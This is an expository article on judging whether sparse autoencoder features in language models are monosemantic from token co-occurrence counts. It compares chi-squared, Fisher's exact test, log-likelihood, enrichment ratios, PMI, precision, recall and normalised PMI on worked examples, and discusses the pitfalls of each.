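# Measuring whether sparse autoencoder features are monosemantic by token co-occurrence: chi-squared tests, enrichment ratios and their pitfalls

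## Features, tokens and what "monosemantic" claims

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small neural networks that researchers train on a language model's internal activity, hoping to split it into parts that a person can understand. These parts are called features. A trained SAE may have thousands or millions of them, all unnamed. An easy way to name a feature is to count which tokens (pieces of text) it responds to. If it is active on the word "the" far more often than expected by chance, researchers can call it the "the" feature, and if it responds to little else, they can call it monosemantic, meaning that it responds to only one concept. Whether these old and simple statistics justify the label depends on what "feature", "token" and "monosemantic" mean.

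### From neurons to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, word pieces or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. In non-Latin scripts, a token can be smaller than a character. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Arabic letter ث, which its model reads as two tokens. A token type is an entry in the vocabulary, and a token position is one place in a text. A co-occurrence test counts positions and treats types as candidate labels for a feature.

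At every position in the text, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Reading these one neuron at a time works badly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic cite a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, they found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

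The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Bricken and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons can lower a model's loss even without superposition. Suppose a model has a single neuron, either on or off, and the text has four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.69. They concluded that redesigning the model would not eliminate such neurons, and that it was more promising to leave the model unchanged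 and decompose its activations afterwards.

An SAE does this in two steps. Write x for the model's activations at one position. The encoder computes an activation value for each feature i,

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i ,$$

where W_e is a matrix of learned weights, b_d and b_e are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum of directions d_i, one per feature:

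$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Training minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. The penalty pushes most activations to exactly zero, so the SAE has to reconstruct x at each position from a few features out of a large dictionary. Some papers call the features "latents".

SAE dictionaries have grown quickly. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. A feature is active at a position when its value there exceeds a stated threshold, which in this paper was zero. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten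 million tokens, so token counts from that sample could not be used to label them.

### A claim in two parts

*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) takes a formal definition from earlier work. The definition divides all inputs into non-overlapping sets, one for each concept, where a concept is a property of the input that most humans would recognise. A unit is monosemantic if all the inputs that activate it lie in the same set. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) says less formally that a monosemantic feature activates on a single coherent concept and not on multiple unrelated patterns.

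Calling a feature monosemantic means claiming that its activations share a concept and that none of them belong to a second, unrelated one. A dozen well-chosen examples can make the first claim plausible, but the second is about all text, so it can be false because of passages nobody looked at. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain 0.1 activations on average. Someone whose sample happened to include only the Socrates passages would wrongly label the feature "Socrates".

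The definition also depends heavily on the list of concepts. A feature that fires strongly on apostrophes and weakly on commas is polysemantic if the two are separate concepts, but not if punctuation is a single concept. Zhang and Wang treat monosemanticity as relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail, and concede that nobody has the full set for real language models. A single input in real text can also involve several concepts. In their example of a syllogism about Socrates, the token "Socrates" is at once a particular string, a person's name, the subject of a premise and something like a logical variable.

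A feature can meet the definition without firing every time the concept appears. Bricken and colleagues distinguish specificity (when the feature is on, the context is usually present) from sensitivity (when the context is present, the feature is usually on), and they regard specificity as more important for ruling out polysemanticity. *Position* (2025), which recommends SAEs as tools for discovery, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. This seems to require both properties.

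### Why count tokens

Checking either part of the claim requires knowing where in a text the concept is present. For a concept like sarcasm or bugs in code, somebody has to judge where it is present. According to *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025), the standard approaches are to look by hand for the tokens or contexts that strongly activate a feature, or to show such contexts to a language model and ask it for a hypothesis. Yan and colleagues say the labour involved is one of the main obstacles to measuring monosemanticity at scale.

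Checking whether a token is present requires no judgement, so a computer can do it at a hundred million positions, and two people who run the same count get the same answer. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, chose to study features that respond to a single vocabulary item because the vocabulary supplies the ground truth. The same check works for sets of tokens. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. But Templeton and colleagues, looking back on that analysis eight months later, wrote that the technique does not generalise to more abstract features, and used a language model's ratings instead.

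How many features are about one token at all? Cho and colleagues looked at the 20 tokens that activate each feature most strongly and set three conditions. The gap between the highest and second-highest activation had to be at least 30% of the highest; one token and its variants had to fill at least 60% of the 20 places; and the token had to be a complete word, which in practice meant one with a space before it. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, 364 features passed, 91% of them in the earliest layer. Cho and colleagues report this as 1.48%, but their denominator is the width of a single layer. Against all 294,912 features in the model's twelve layers it is about 0.12%. On their measure the figure for the larger Gemma-2-9B is 0.14%. Without the complete-word condition the count for GPT-2 Small rises from 364 to 4,227, so most of the features that pick out one token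 pick out a word fragment, or some other token with no space before it. (The apostrophe in "let's" would fail that condition.)

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, calling a feature "monosemantic" only if a single token activates it. The paper studies transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. Across 10,000 samples from an image-caption dataset, 4 of 40,960 features qualified, while about half were active for between 21 and 100 distinct tokens. A feature that fired on "dog", "Dog" and "puppy" would fail this test even if it represented a single concept. The result is therefore much better evidence of how rarely features respond to only one token than of how many concepts they represent.

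One token can also have several meanings, just as several tokens can share one meaning. *From Tokens to Concepts* (2026), which applies SAEs to document search, starts from this observation and shows that different features are active for different senses of "bank". Single-token features are also usually not the ones researchers most want. On the five-point complexity scale in *Towards Universality* (2024), "the token '('" scores 1 and "feelings of togetherness" scores 5. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) treats features tied to a small set of tokens as likely "token reconstruction" features, which exist at least partly because the SAE has to rebuild the token's identity.

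### The apostrophe feature

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of using token counts as evidence of monosemanticity, in SAEs trained on small Pythia models. Cunningham and colleagues sorted the activations of feature 556 into ranges by strength and counted the tokens in each range. Most of the activations were on apostrophes, which dominated the strong ranges, while the weaker ones included other punctuation. The main text lists the feature among those that activate only on apostrophes, but the histogram's caption uses the more careful wording "the majority".

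Cunningham and colleagues drew the same histogram for the coordinate of the model's own activations that best represented an apostrophe. Apostrophes also made up a large fraction of its upper range, but very little of its middle and lower ranges. The researchers call the coordinate polysemantic. Someone who counted only the strongest activations might have given the feature and the coordinate the same label.

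Feature 556 fires on only some apostrophes. Cunningham and colleagues show a second feature for the apostrophe in "I'll" and "we'll" and a third for "don't" and "won't", and they came across another for names like O'Brien. When they removed feature 556 from the model's activity, its prediction of "s" as the next token worsened most. A fuller label would therefore be something like "apostrophe before s". The count gives "apostrophe", which is correct but doesn't distinguish this feature from the other apostrophe features.

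The example is also hand-picked. Cunningham and colleagues used a test sentence to search for an apostrophe feature, and passed over two features that responded more strongly before choosing this one. They add that the histogram works only for features that activate on a small set of tokens. The example shows that such features exist, but not how common they are.

### The labelling procedure and what it assumes

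The labelling procedure extends the apostrophe histogram to a whole dictionary. We run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, and record the token and the active features at every position. For each feature and token, we count the positions where they occur together and test whether that count differs from what we would expect if they were independent, for instance with a chi-squared test. To exclude associations that are statistically significant but weak, we require the token's share of the feature's activations to exceed its share of all text by some minimum factor. We also drop features with too few activations to judge. We name each remaining feature after its most strongly associated token, and call the feature monosemantic if that token is far enough ahead of the others.

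This sequence is not an established protocol, but each of its parts has a precedent. *From Tokens to Concepts* tests the co-occurrence of tokens and features with a binomial test and keeps the pairs that pass at 95% confidence. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides how often a group of features is active on a grammatical category by how often the category occurs, which is an enrichment ratio for word classes instead of tokens. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) carries out the naming step without any test, labelling each feature with the five tokens that activated it most strongly. Any feature that activated at least once received a label this way, and 99.0% of the 131,072 features did so over 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text.

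Between the count and the word "monosemantic" lie a number of inferences:

1. The overlap is larger than chance would produce, and the counts are large enough for the test to tell.
2. The association is strong as well as detectable. Most of the feature's activations fall on the token (precision), and, if the label is to work in both directions, the feature fires on most of the token's occurrences (recall). Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, warn that activating examples can look monosemantic without revealing how reliably the feature fires on similar text.
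3. Other reasonable cutoffs would give the same label. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that a feature named after the Golden Gate Bridge fits its name only at very high activations, which the post puts, by eye, at under 10% of the total.
4. The winning token is not a by-product of how many pairs somebody tried. With thousands of candidate features, as *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out, chance alone yields many apparent correlations.
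5. The token itself accounts for the overlap, and not its frequency, the topic of the surrounding text or passages that recur in the corpus.
6. The feature encodes the token, and not a context or a concept that the token tends to accompany. The opposite mistake is just as possible: *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that supposed reasoning features respond to the wording that goes with reasoning.
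7. The language model has learned the feature and uses it. An SAE trains on activations alone, so its features could in theory, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge, reflect structure in the text that has no bearing on how the network works.

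## The two-by-two table and the chi-squared test

The number of times a feature fires on a token means little without a baseline. A feature that fires 10,000 times will fire on the token " the" (with its leading space) hundreds of times even if it is unrelated to the word, because " the" is so common. The two-by-two table, or contingency table, holds the counts needed to calculate this baseline, and the chi-squared test measures how far the observed count departs from it.

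### Filling in the table

Take one feature and one token type and go through the corpus position by position. At each position, the feature is either active or inactive, and the token there either is or isn't the one we chose. Every position therefore falls into one of four cells:

| | Token present | Token absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | a | b | a + b |
| Feature inactive | c | d | c + d |
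| Total | a + c | b + d | N |

The overlap is a. The first row total, a + b, is the number of times the feature fired, and the first column total, a + c, is the number of times the token occurred. A program only needs to count these three numbers and N, since the other cells follow by subtraction. For a typical feature and token, nearly all of the corpus falls in d.

If the feature and the token were independent, the feature would fire on the same share of the token's occurrences as of all positions. The expected overlap would then be

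$$E_a = \frac{(a+b)(a+c)}{N},$$

and the other three expected counts follow the same pattern, row total times column total divided by N.

Cunningham and colleagues' histograms of the apostrophe feature's tokens cover only the top row of this table, for many tokens at once. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reduces the same row to one number, the entropy of the tokens at positions where a feature is above zero, which is low when the feature fires mostly on a few tokens. Neither method uses the bottom row, so neither shows whether a feature fires on " the" more often than a randomly firing feature would. This matters little for a feature that fires mostly on apostrophes, which are a small part of any text, but a lot for one whose most frequent token is " the" at 6% of its activations, because " the" is common throughout English text.

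### At this position, or anywhere in the passage

Some studies count whole passages instead of positions. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) compares two sets of protein sequences by counting the sequences in each set where a feature fires at all. *KTAE* (2025), which is about training language models on mathematics and involves no SAE, counts sampled answers by whether a token occurs anywhere in the answer and whether the answer is correct. Moore's *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events* counts pairs of translated sentences in which an English word and a French word both appear.

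A table of passages has the same four cells as a table of positions but can give a very different result. Suppose a feature fires on whatever token follows " bank". Its overlap with " bank" is essentially zero in a table of positions and as large as it can be in a table of passages. Common tokens are also a problem in a table of passages, because nearly every passage contains them. If a million positions are divided into 10,000 passages of 100 tokens each, and " the" makes up 5% of all tokens, scattered at random, about 99.4% of the passages will contain " the". That leaves only about 60 passages for measuring how often the feature fires without it.

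A table that counts passages suits properties of a whole text, such as its topic or whether an answer is correct. The label "fires on this token" describes individual token positions, so testing it requires a table that counts positions.

### From four counts to one statistic

The chi-squared statistic, which goes back to the statistician Karl Pearson, takes the gap between the observed count O and the expected count E in each cell, squares it, divides by E and adds up the four results:

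$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E} = \frac{N(ad-bc)^2}{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}.$$

The two forms are equal because the gap has the same size in all four cells. With the row and column totals fixed, one more overlap means one fewer position in b, one fewer in c and one more in d. A single cell therefore determines the other three, so the table has one degree of freedom.

If the feature and the token are independent and the expected counts are large enough, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. It then exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of samples and 10.83 in about 0.1%. The p-value is the probability, under independence, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed.

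The chi-squared statistic squares the difference between the observed and expected overlap, so a feature that fires on a token less often than expected can score as highly as one that fires on it more often. Anyone using the test to label features also has to check that the overlap is above its expected value. For this reason, Moore uses a one-sided test, which counts only overlaps larger than expected.

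### Three worked pairs

Here are three feature–token pairs in a corpus of 1,000,000 positions:

| | Pair A: " bank" | Pair B: " the" | Pair C: a rare token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the feature is active | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Times the token occurs | 2,000 | 50,000 | 10 |
| a (overlap) | 400 | 600 | 1 |
| b | 600 | 9,400 | 19 |
| c | 1,600 | 49,400 | 9 |
| d | 997,400 | 940,600 | 999,971 |
| Expected overlap | 2 | 500 | 0.0002 |
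| Chi-squared | about 79,400 | about 21.3 | about 5,000 |

In pair B, the overlap is 100 more than expected, so every cell differs from its expected count by 100, and the squared difference is 10,000. Dividing this by the four expected counts (500, 9,500, 49,500 and 940,500) gives 20, 1.05, 0.20 and 0.01. These add up to about 21.3, and nearly all of that comes from the cell with the smallest expected count.

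All three results pass any usual significance level. Pair A reflects a strong association, since the feature activates on " bank" 400 times where chance would give 2. In Pair B the p-value is about 0.000004, but the overlap is only 1.2 times what chance predicts and 94% of the feature's activations fall on other tokens, so it should not be called a " the" feature. Pair C's chi-squared statistic is more than 200 times Pair B's because of a single coincidence. The results for Pairs B and C are misleading for different reasons, and correcting one problem can make the other worse.

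### Huge samples make trivial departures significant

The result for Pair B depends on how much text we used. If every cell of a table grows tenfold, so does chi-squared. With the same proportions in a corpus of 100,000 positions, Pair B would score 2.13, with a p-value of about 0.14, and we would drop it. With 100 million positions it would score about 2,130. At that size, an overlap of 50,425 would be enough to pass at the 5% level, even though it is less than 1% above the expected 50,000.

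Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, objected to the use of such tests in corpus linguistics. He argued that the null hypothesis, that two things are unrelated, is never exactly true in language because people don't choose words at random. A test can therefore show only whether we had enough data to detect the relationship. He gives the example of supermarket purchases of cat food and shoe polish. A thousand shopping trips would show no connection between them, but a billion very likely would, because both might sell slightly better on Saturdays, or in towns, or to richer people.

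He also ran an experiment with 820 long texts from the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words, assigning half of them at random to each of two subcorpora. For each word he built a two-by-two table, with the subcorpora as columns and the word's presence or absence as rows, and calculated how much a cell contributed to chi-squared on average. If individual words had been scattered at random, the average contribution would have been 0.5. It was 18.76 for the ten most common words and generally fell as words became less common, reaching 1.15 for the rarest group. By the usual standard, very many words differed significantly between the two subcorpora, even though the texts had been divided at random.

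This is in one way worse than the problem with Pair B, where the test detects a real but unimportant association. In the experiment there was no systematic difference to detect, and the test still failed, because a text that uses a word once tends to use it again, so the positions are not independent.

The same objection applies to feature–token pairs. A feature that responds to any pattern in text, such as legal prose or the ends of sentences, will co-occur with most common tokens slightly more or less often than chance predicts. With enough text, nearly all of those differences become statistically significant.

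There is less agreement on what to do instead. Koplenig (2019) argued that corpus linguists should abandon significance testing altogether, because their data do not meet the assumptions needed to generalise from a corpus to a language. *Getting rid of the Chi-square and Log-likelihood tests* is milder and recommends two other tests. Kilgarriff preferred to look at the size of the difference. In *Help in Applying Appropriate Statistical Test and Its Interpretation*, a mailing-list reply to a student, Kilgarriff (2010) gave his rule of thumb for comparing two types of text, which was to count a difference only if one frequency is more than twice the other. Pair A would easily pass this rule, and Pair B would fail it. His 2005 paper also cites an experiment by Korhonen and colleagues on learning which grammatical constructions a verb can take. A simple threshold on relative frequency gave better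 results than either of the two significance tests they tried, though it was poor at finding rare constructions.

I think the chi-squared test still has some use for features, because it can remove pairs whose overlap is close to chance. But in a corpus of millions of positions, even very weak associations can pass it.

### Tiny expected counts break the approximation

Pair C fails for another reason. The chi-squared distribution is an approximation that assumes the overlap varies around its expected value in roughly a bell curve. When the expected overlap is 0.0002, the distribution is nothing like a bell curve, because the overlap is almost always 0 and very occasionally 1. An overlap of 1 is about 71 standard deviations above the mean, so the chi-squared statistic is about 71 squared, or 5,000. The chi-squared distribution would then give a p-value with more than a thousand zeros after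 the decimal point.

The true probability of at least one overlap is about 0.0002, because each of the token's ten occurrences has a 20-in-a-million chance of landing on a position where the feature is active. That is small, but a dictionary has so many token-feature pairs like this one that chance alone will produce many overlaps.

Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, demonstrated this problem by testing which words occur next to each other unusually often in 31,777 words of financial text from a Swiss bank. Pairs such as "instance 280", whose two words each occurred only once and were adjacent, all scored 31,777, because chi-squared equals N, its highest possible value, when b and c are both zero. "Mineral water", which occurred ten times, scored only 24,442. Naming features after the token with the highest chi-squared score will favor rare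 tokens in the same way.

A common safeguard, the rule of five, is to trust the test only when every expected count is at least 5. Dunning considered the test applicable to only 11 of the 2,693 word pairs he analysed, and all 11 contained "the". The rule is just as restrictive for SAE features. If a feature fires 1,000 times in a million positions, a token must occur at least 5,000 times to satisfy the rule, and only very common tokens do. Many features fire far less often. The average feature in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE would fire fewer than ten times in a million positions. Even Pair A breaks the rule, with an expected overlap of 2. Its p-value is therefore unreliable, but 400 overlaps are so far beyond chance that the conclusion still holds.

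More text raises the expected counts, and with enough of it most pairs will satisfy the rule, but it also makes weak associations like Pair B's more statistically significant. Several changes to the calculation avoid this trade-off.

Yates's correction subtracts ½ from each gap before squaring, to allow for the fact that counts are whole numbers. It lowers Pair C's score from about 5,000 to about 1,250, which is nowhere near enough. (The protein study also uses a ½, but for another purpose. It adds ½ to all four cells when it calculates the strength of an association.)

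Fisher's exact test does without the approximation. It keeps the row and column totals fixed and calculates the probability of each possible table under independence:

$$P(a) = \frac{(a+b)!\,(c+d)!\,(a+c)!\,(b+d)!}{N!\;a!\;b!\;c!\;d!}.$$

The one-sided p-value is the sum of the probabilities of the observed overlap and every larger one, which for Pair C is the 0.0002 found above. *KTAE* uses this test because it has only 8 or 16 sampled answers to each question. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applies the one-sided version to SAEs trained on models of single cells, to check whether the 20 genes that activate a feature most strongly are concentrated in known biological groups.

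Dunning's own proposal was the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how well the data fit with and without the assumption of independence:

$$G^2 = 2\sum O \ln\frac{O}{E}.$$

It uses the same distribution and cutoffs as chi-squared but behaves much better when counts are small. Pair A scores about 3,713, Pair B about 20.1 and Pair C about 15.2. Pair B's score hardly changes because its expected counts were already large enough, while Pair C's score drops from far above Pair B's to below it. Pair C's p-value becomes about 0.0001, half the exact p-value.

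Moore saw no need to accept even a factor-of-two error, though it is far smaller than an error of a thousand orders of magnitude. In his data, 500,000 pairs of English and French sentences, p-values based on the log-likelihood ratio could make the estimated share of chance associations about eight times too low. Fisher's exact test had a reputation for being too slow for large corpora, but with a few shortcuts Moore's calculation took 66.7 minutes with it and 57.4 with the approximation. He also showed that G² is 2N times the mutual information between the two words, which measures how much knowing about one reduces uncertainty about the other, so G² grows with the corpus just as chi-squared does. Neither G² nor Fisher's test resolves Kilgarriff's objection, since even an exact p-value for a trivial association is tiny when N is huge.

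### Choosing grammar neurons with Pearson's test

In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) used the chi-squared test to select neurons, rather than SAE features, tied to parts of speech in Llama-3-8B. They gave the model unfinished sentences whose next word was clearly a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. For each sentence, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the prediction and marked the top 5% of the 14,336 feed-forward neurons in each of the model's 32 layers. They then counted how often each neuron was marked for each part of speech. Unlike a token table, which records activity at the current token, these counts record influence on the next word.

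After keeping the 100 neurons most frequently marked for each part of speech in each layer, they tried two versions of Pearson's chi-squared test. The goodness-of-fit version compares a neuron's four counts with the shares of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the data. The independence version adds a second row for the sentences in which the neuron was not marked, making a two-by-four table. Both have three degrees of freedom, so the cutoff at the 0.05 significance level they used is 7.81.

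When the expected shares come from the same sentences, the independence statistic equals the goodness-of-fit statistic divided by the share of sentences in which the neuron was not marked. For a neuron marked in half the sentences, it is twice as large. This fits what Saki Norouzi and colleagues observed when they compared the tests. Both ranked neurons in a similar order, but goodness of fit kept fewer of them, which is why they chose it. For an SAE feature active at 1% of positions, the two statistics would differ by about 1%.

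The paper's layer counts add up to 6,623 candidate neurons, of which 5,228 (79%) passed the chi-squared test. For each layer, Saki Norouzi and colleagues then trained a classifier on other sentences to predict the next word's part of speech from which of the selected neurons were marked. Accuracy averaged 84%, compared with about 42% for always guessing "noun". But in nearly every layer, accuracy was the same to two decimal places before and after the chi-squared test, so there is little sign that the test did more than make the set of neurons smaller. The paper mentions no correction for running thousands of tests.

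Disabling the 5,228 neurons changed the part of speech of the predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random neurons. This is good evidence that the selected neurons matter to the model's predictions, but weaker evidence for the test, because only unusually influential neurons were candidates. Disabling equally influential neurons that had failed the test would have been a more informative comparison.

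*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) found that a compact group of SAE features supports each part of speech, with larger groups for open classes, such as nouns, than for closed ones. But the features also partly tracked particular words, positions in the text and quirks of the grammatical annotation. A feature could be significantly associated with adverbs because it responds to a handful of common ones, and the chi-squared statistic would not distinguish it from a feature that responds to adverbs in general.

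## Enrichment ratios, precision and recall: how strong the association is

Chi-squared grows with the corpus, so it can't measure how strong an association is. Šuster (2011), in seminar slides on words that habitually occur together, contrasts "dangerous and", which is highly significant but not much more common than chance predicts, with "dangerous driving", which is far more common than chance predicts. Pair B, the feature that fires slightly too often on " the", resembles "dangerous and". To tell it apart from a real token feature, we need measures that depend on the proportions in the corpus and not on its size.

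### The enrichment ratio and its logarithm

The enrichment ratio divides the token's share of the positions where the feature is active by its share of all positions:

$$\frac{P(\text{token}\mid\text{active})}{P(\text{token})} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{(a+c)/N} = \frac{a}{E_a}.$$

The enrichment ratio is the observed overlap divided by the expected overlap, so independence gives a ratio of 1. In Pair A, " bank" makes up 40% of the feature's activations and 0.2% of the corpus, so the ratio is 200.

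Swapping the feature and the token gives the same ratio. Pair A's feature is active on 20% of the occurrences of " bank" and on 0.1% of all positions, also a ratio of 200. The ratio therefore can't distinguish a feature that fires almost only on the token from one that fires on almost every occurrence of it.

The logarithm of the enrichment ratio is pointwise mutual information (PMI). Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, proposed it as a cheaper and more objective way to find associated words than asking people. They called it the association ratio:

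$$I(x,y) = \log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}.$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the base-2 logarithm of the fraction P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y)). In an example from Church and Hanks, the words most strongly associated with "doctors" by PMI were "dentists", "nurses", "treating", "treat" and "hospitals", in that order. If x means "the feature is active" and y means "the token is present", the fraction is the enrichment ratio, so each additional bit of PMI doubles the ratio. PMI and the ratio always rank pairs in the same order, so they share the same faults.

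### Five measures, three pairs

Precision is a/(a+b), the share of the feature's activations that fall on the token. Recall is a/(a+c), the share of the token's occurrences on which the feature fires.

The odds ratio, ad/bc, divides the odds of finding the token where the feature is active (a/b) by the odds where the feature is inactive (c/d). For Pair A it is about twice the enrichment ratio, mostly because the odds ratio uses the odds of 400 to 600, or 0.67, while the enrichment ratio uses the share, 400 out of 1,000, or 0.40.

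The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

$$\phi = \frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Phi squared is chi-squared divided by N, so phi removes the effect of corpus size from the test statistic. When the feature and the token are both rare and overlap far more than chance predicts, phi is close to the square root of precision times recall. For Pair A, that is √(0.4 × 0.2), or 0.28.

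| | Pair A: " bank" | Pair B: " the" | Pair C: a rare token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment ratio | 200 | 1.2 | 5,000 |
| PMI, in bits | 7.6 | 0.26 | 12.3 |
| Odds ratio | about 416 | about 1.22 | about 5,850 |
| Precision | 40% | 6% | 5% |
| Recall | 20% | 1.2% | 10% |
| Phi | 0.28 | 0.005 | 0.07 |

Pair C has the highest enrichment ratio, but that ratio is based on a single co-occurrence. Chi-squared ranks Pair A first, and precision, recall and phi do so by a wide margin.

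Precision ranks Pair B above Pair C, but only because " the" is so common that a feature firing at random would have a precision of about 5%. Similarly, a feature that is active everywhere has a recall of 100% for every token. Precision and recall therefore both need a baseline, which the enrichment ratio supplies.

### A ceiling for common tokens

Precision can't exceed 1, so

$$\frac{P(\text{token}\mid\text{active})}{P(\text{token})} \le \frac{1}{P(\text{token})}.$$

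Precision can't exceed 1, so the enrichment ratio can't exceed 1/P(token), which is 20 for a token like " the" that makes up 5% of the text. A feature that fired on every " the" and nothing else would score 20, while Pair C scores 5,000. Recall can't exceed 1 either, so the ratio also can't exceed 1/P(active). A feature active at a tenth of all positions is limited to 10, whatever the token.

Any fixed cutoff therefore favors rare tokens over common ones. With a cutoff of 25, no feature could be labelled " the", but a feature that fires 1,000 times in a million positions would pass for any token that occurs 40 times or fewer, as long as the two overlap at least once. Search engine researchers know this bias from PMI. In one collection of news stories, the words with the highest PMI for "tropical" included "trmm", "itto" and "kuroshio", although the collection also contained "forest" and "rain".

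The odds ratio has no such ceiling. If a " the" feature has 90% precision and 90% recall, its enrichment ratio is 18, close to the maximum, and its odds ratio is about 1,700. That is still below Pair C's 5,850, so ranking pairs by odds ratio would still put Pair C first, even though it is a coincidence.

Phi orders the two pairs correctly, at 0.89 against 0.07, but it can reach 1 only if the feature and the token occur equally often. If a feature fires only on " the" after " throughout", and this covers 1% of the occurrences of " the", its precision is perfect but its phi is 0.10, barely above that of Pair C. A single number can't distinguish a narrow feature from a bad one, so it is better to report precision and recall, along with the counts.

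### Smoothing and normalised PMI

Smoothing adds small artificial counts to the table so that a single real coincidence has less effect on the result. The usual correction, which the protein study in the previous section used, adds ½ to all four cells. This prevents division by zero when b or c is zero, but it raises Pair C's odds ratio from about 5,850 to about 8,100, making the association look stronger. The ratio rises because the overlap expected by chance is only 0.0002, and the added ½ is 2,500 times that.

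Adding the same constant k to the observed and the expected overlap works much better:

$$\frac{a+k}{E_a+k}.$$

With k = 1, Pair A's ratio falls from 200 to about 134, Pair B's stays at 1.2 and Pair C's drops from 5,000 to 2. The constant pulls every ratio towards 1, but strongly only where the expected overlap is small. The choice of k is a matter of judgement, since a rare token needs more evidence to score highly when k is larger. Adding k does not remove the ceiling on the ratio, and the flawless " the" feature still scores just under 20.

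Normalised PMI deals with the ceiling instead. It divides PMI by the largest value it could take for two events that occur together this often:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(x,y) = \frac{I(x,y)}{-\log_2 P(x,y)}.$$

The result is 1 if the two always occur together, 0 if they are independent, and approaches −1 if they almost never do. The flawless " the" feature now scores 1. Pair A, a solid association, scores 0.68, and Pair B scores 0.02. Pair C, a coincidence, scores 0.62, so normalisation places it only just below Pair A. A feature that fired only once, on a token that occurred only once, would also score 1, so normalised PMI still needs smoothing or a minimum count.

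Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use normalised PMI to look for surprising patterns in collections of text. They measure it between two features, not between a feature and a token, and they count documents instead of positions. A feature counts as present if it is active anywhere in the document. Their SAE, for the language model Llama 3.3 70B, has 65,536 features, so there are about two billion possible pairs. They look for pairs with high normalised PMI whose labels have dissimilar meanings, because it is unsurprising when features with related labels, such as "dog" and "pet", occur together.

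Jiang and colleagues tested this by hiding ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some of the hidden texts, for example, were in Croatian and full of emojis, and others discussed the rules of baseball in slang. The method recovered the planted combinations, but a language model that read the same collection in ten random orders found them in only some of those orders. In a sample of 5,000 internet comments, they also found that features for offensive language co-occurred with features for race, gender and religion.

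They had considered a simpler measure, the larger of P(i | j) and P(j | i). If i or j were a token instead of a feature, this would be the larger of precision and recall. They found it easier to interpret, and it can show which way an association runs. But it doesn't account for how common each feature is, and so many pairs scored highly that a cutoff was hard to choose. For the real-world data they kept pairs with a normalised PMI above 0.6. Pairs A and C would both have passed, but there is no particular reason to apply a cutoff for features in whole documents to tokens at single positions.

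Jiang and colleagues also noticed that some pairs scored highly only because both features fired on the same or neighbouring tokens. Those pairs reflected poor labels or a shared trigger rather than a correlation between two concepts. The score measured their co-occurrence accurately but didn't identify its cause.

### The other 60%

Pair A's enrichment ratio stays high however it is smoothed. But 600 of the feature's 1,000 activations fall on tokens other than " bank", and none of the measures so far depends on which tokens those are, because the two-by-two table counts them all together. If they are " banks", " lender" and " deposit", the feature may well respond to a single concept, for which " bank" is too narrow a label. If they are in Korean text, the feature is polysemantic.

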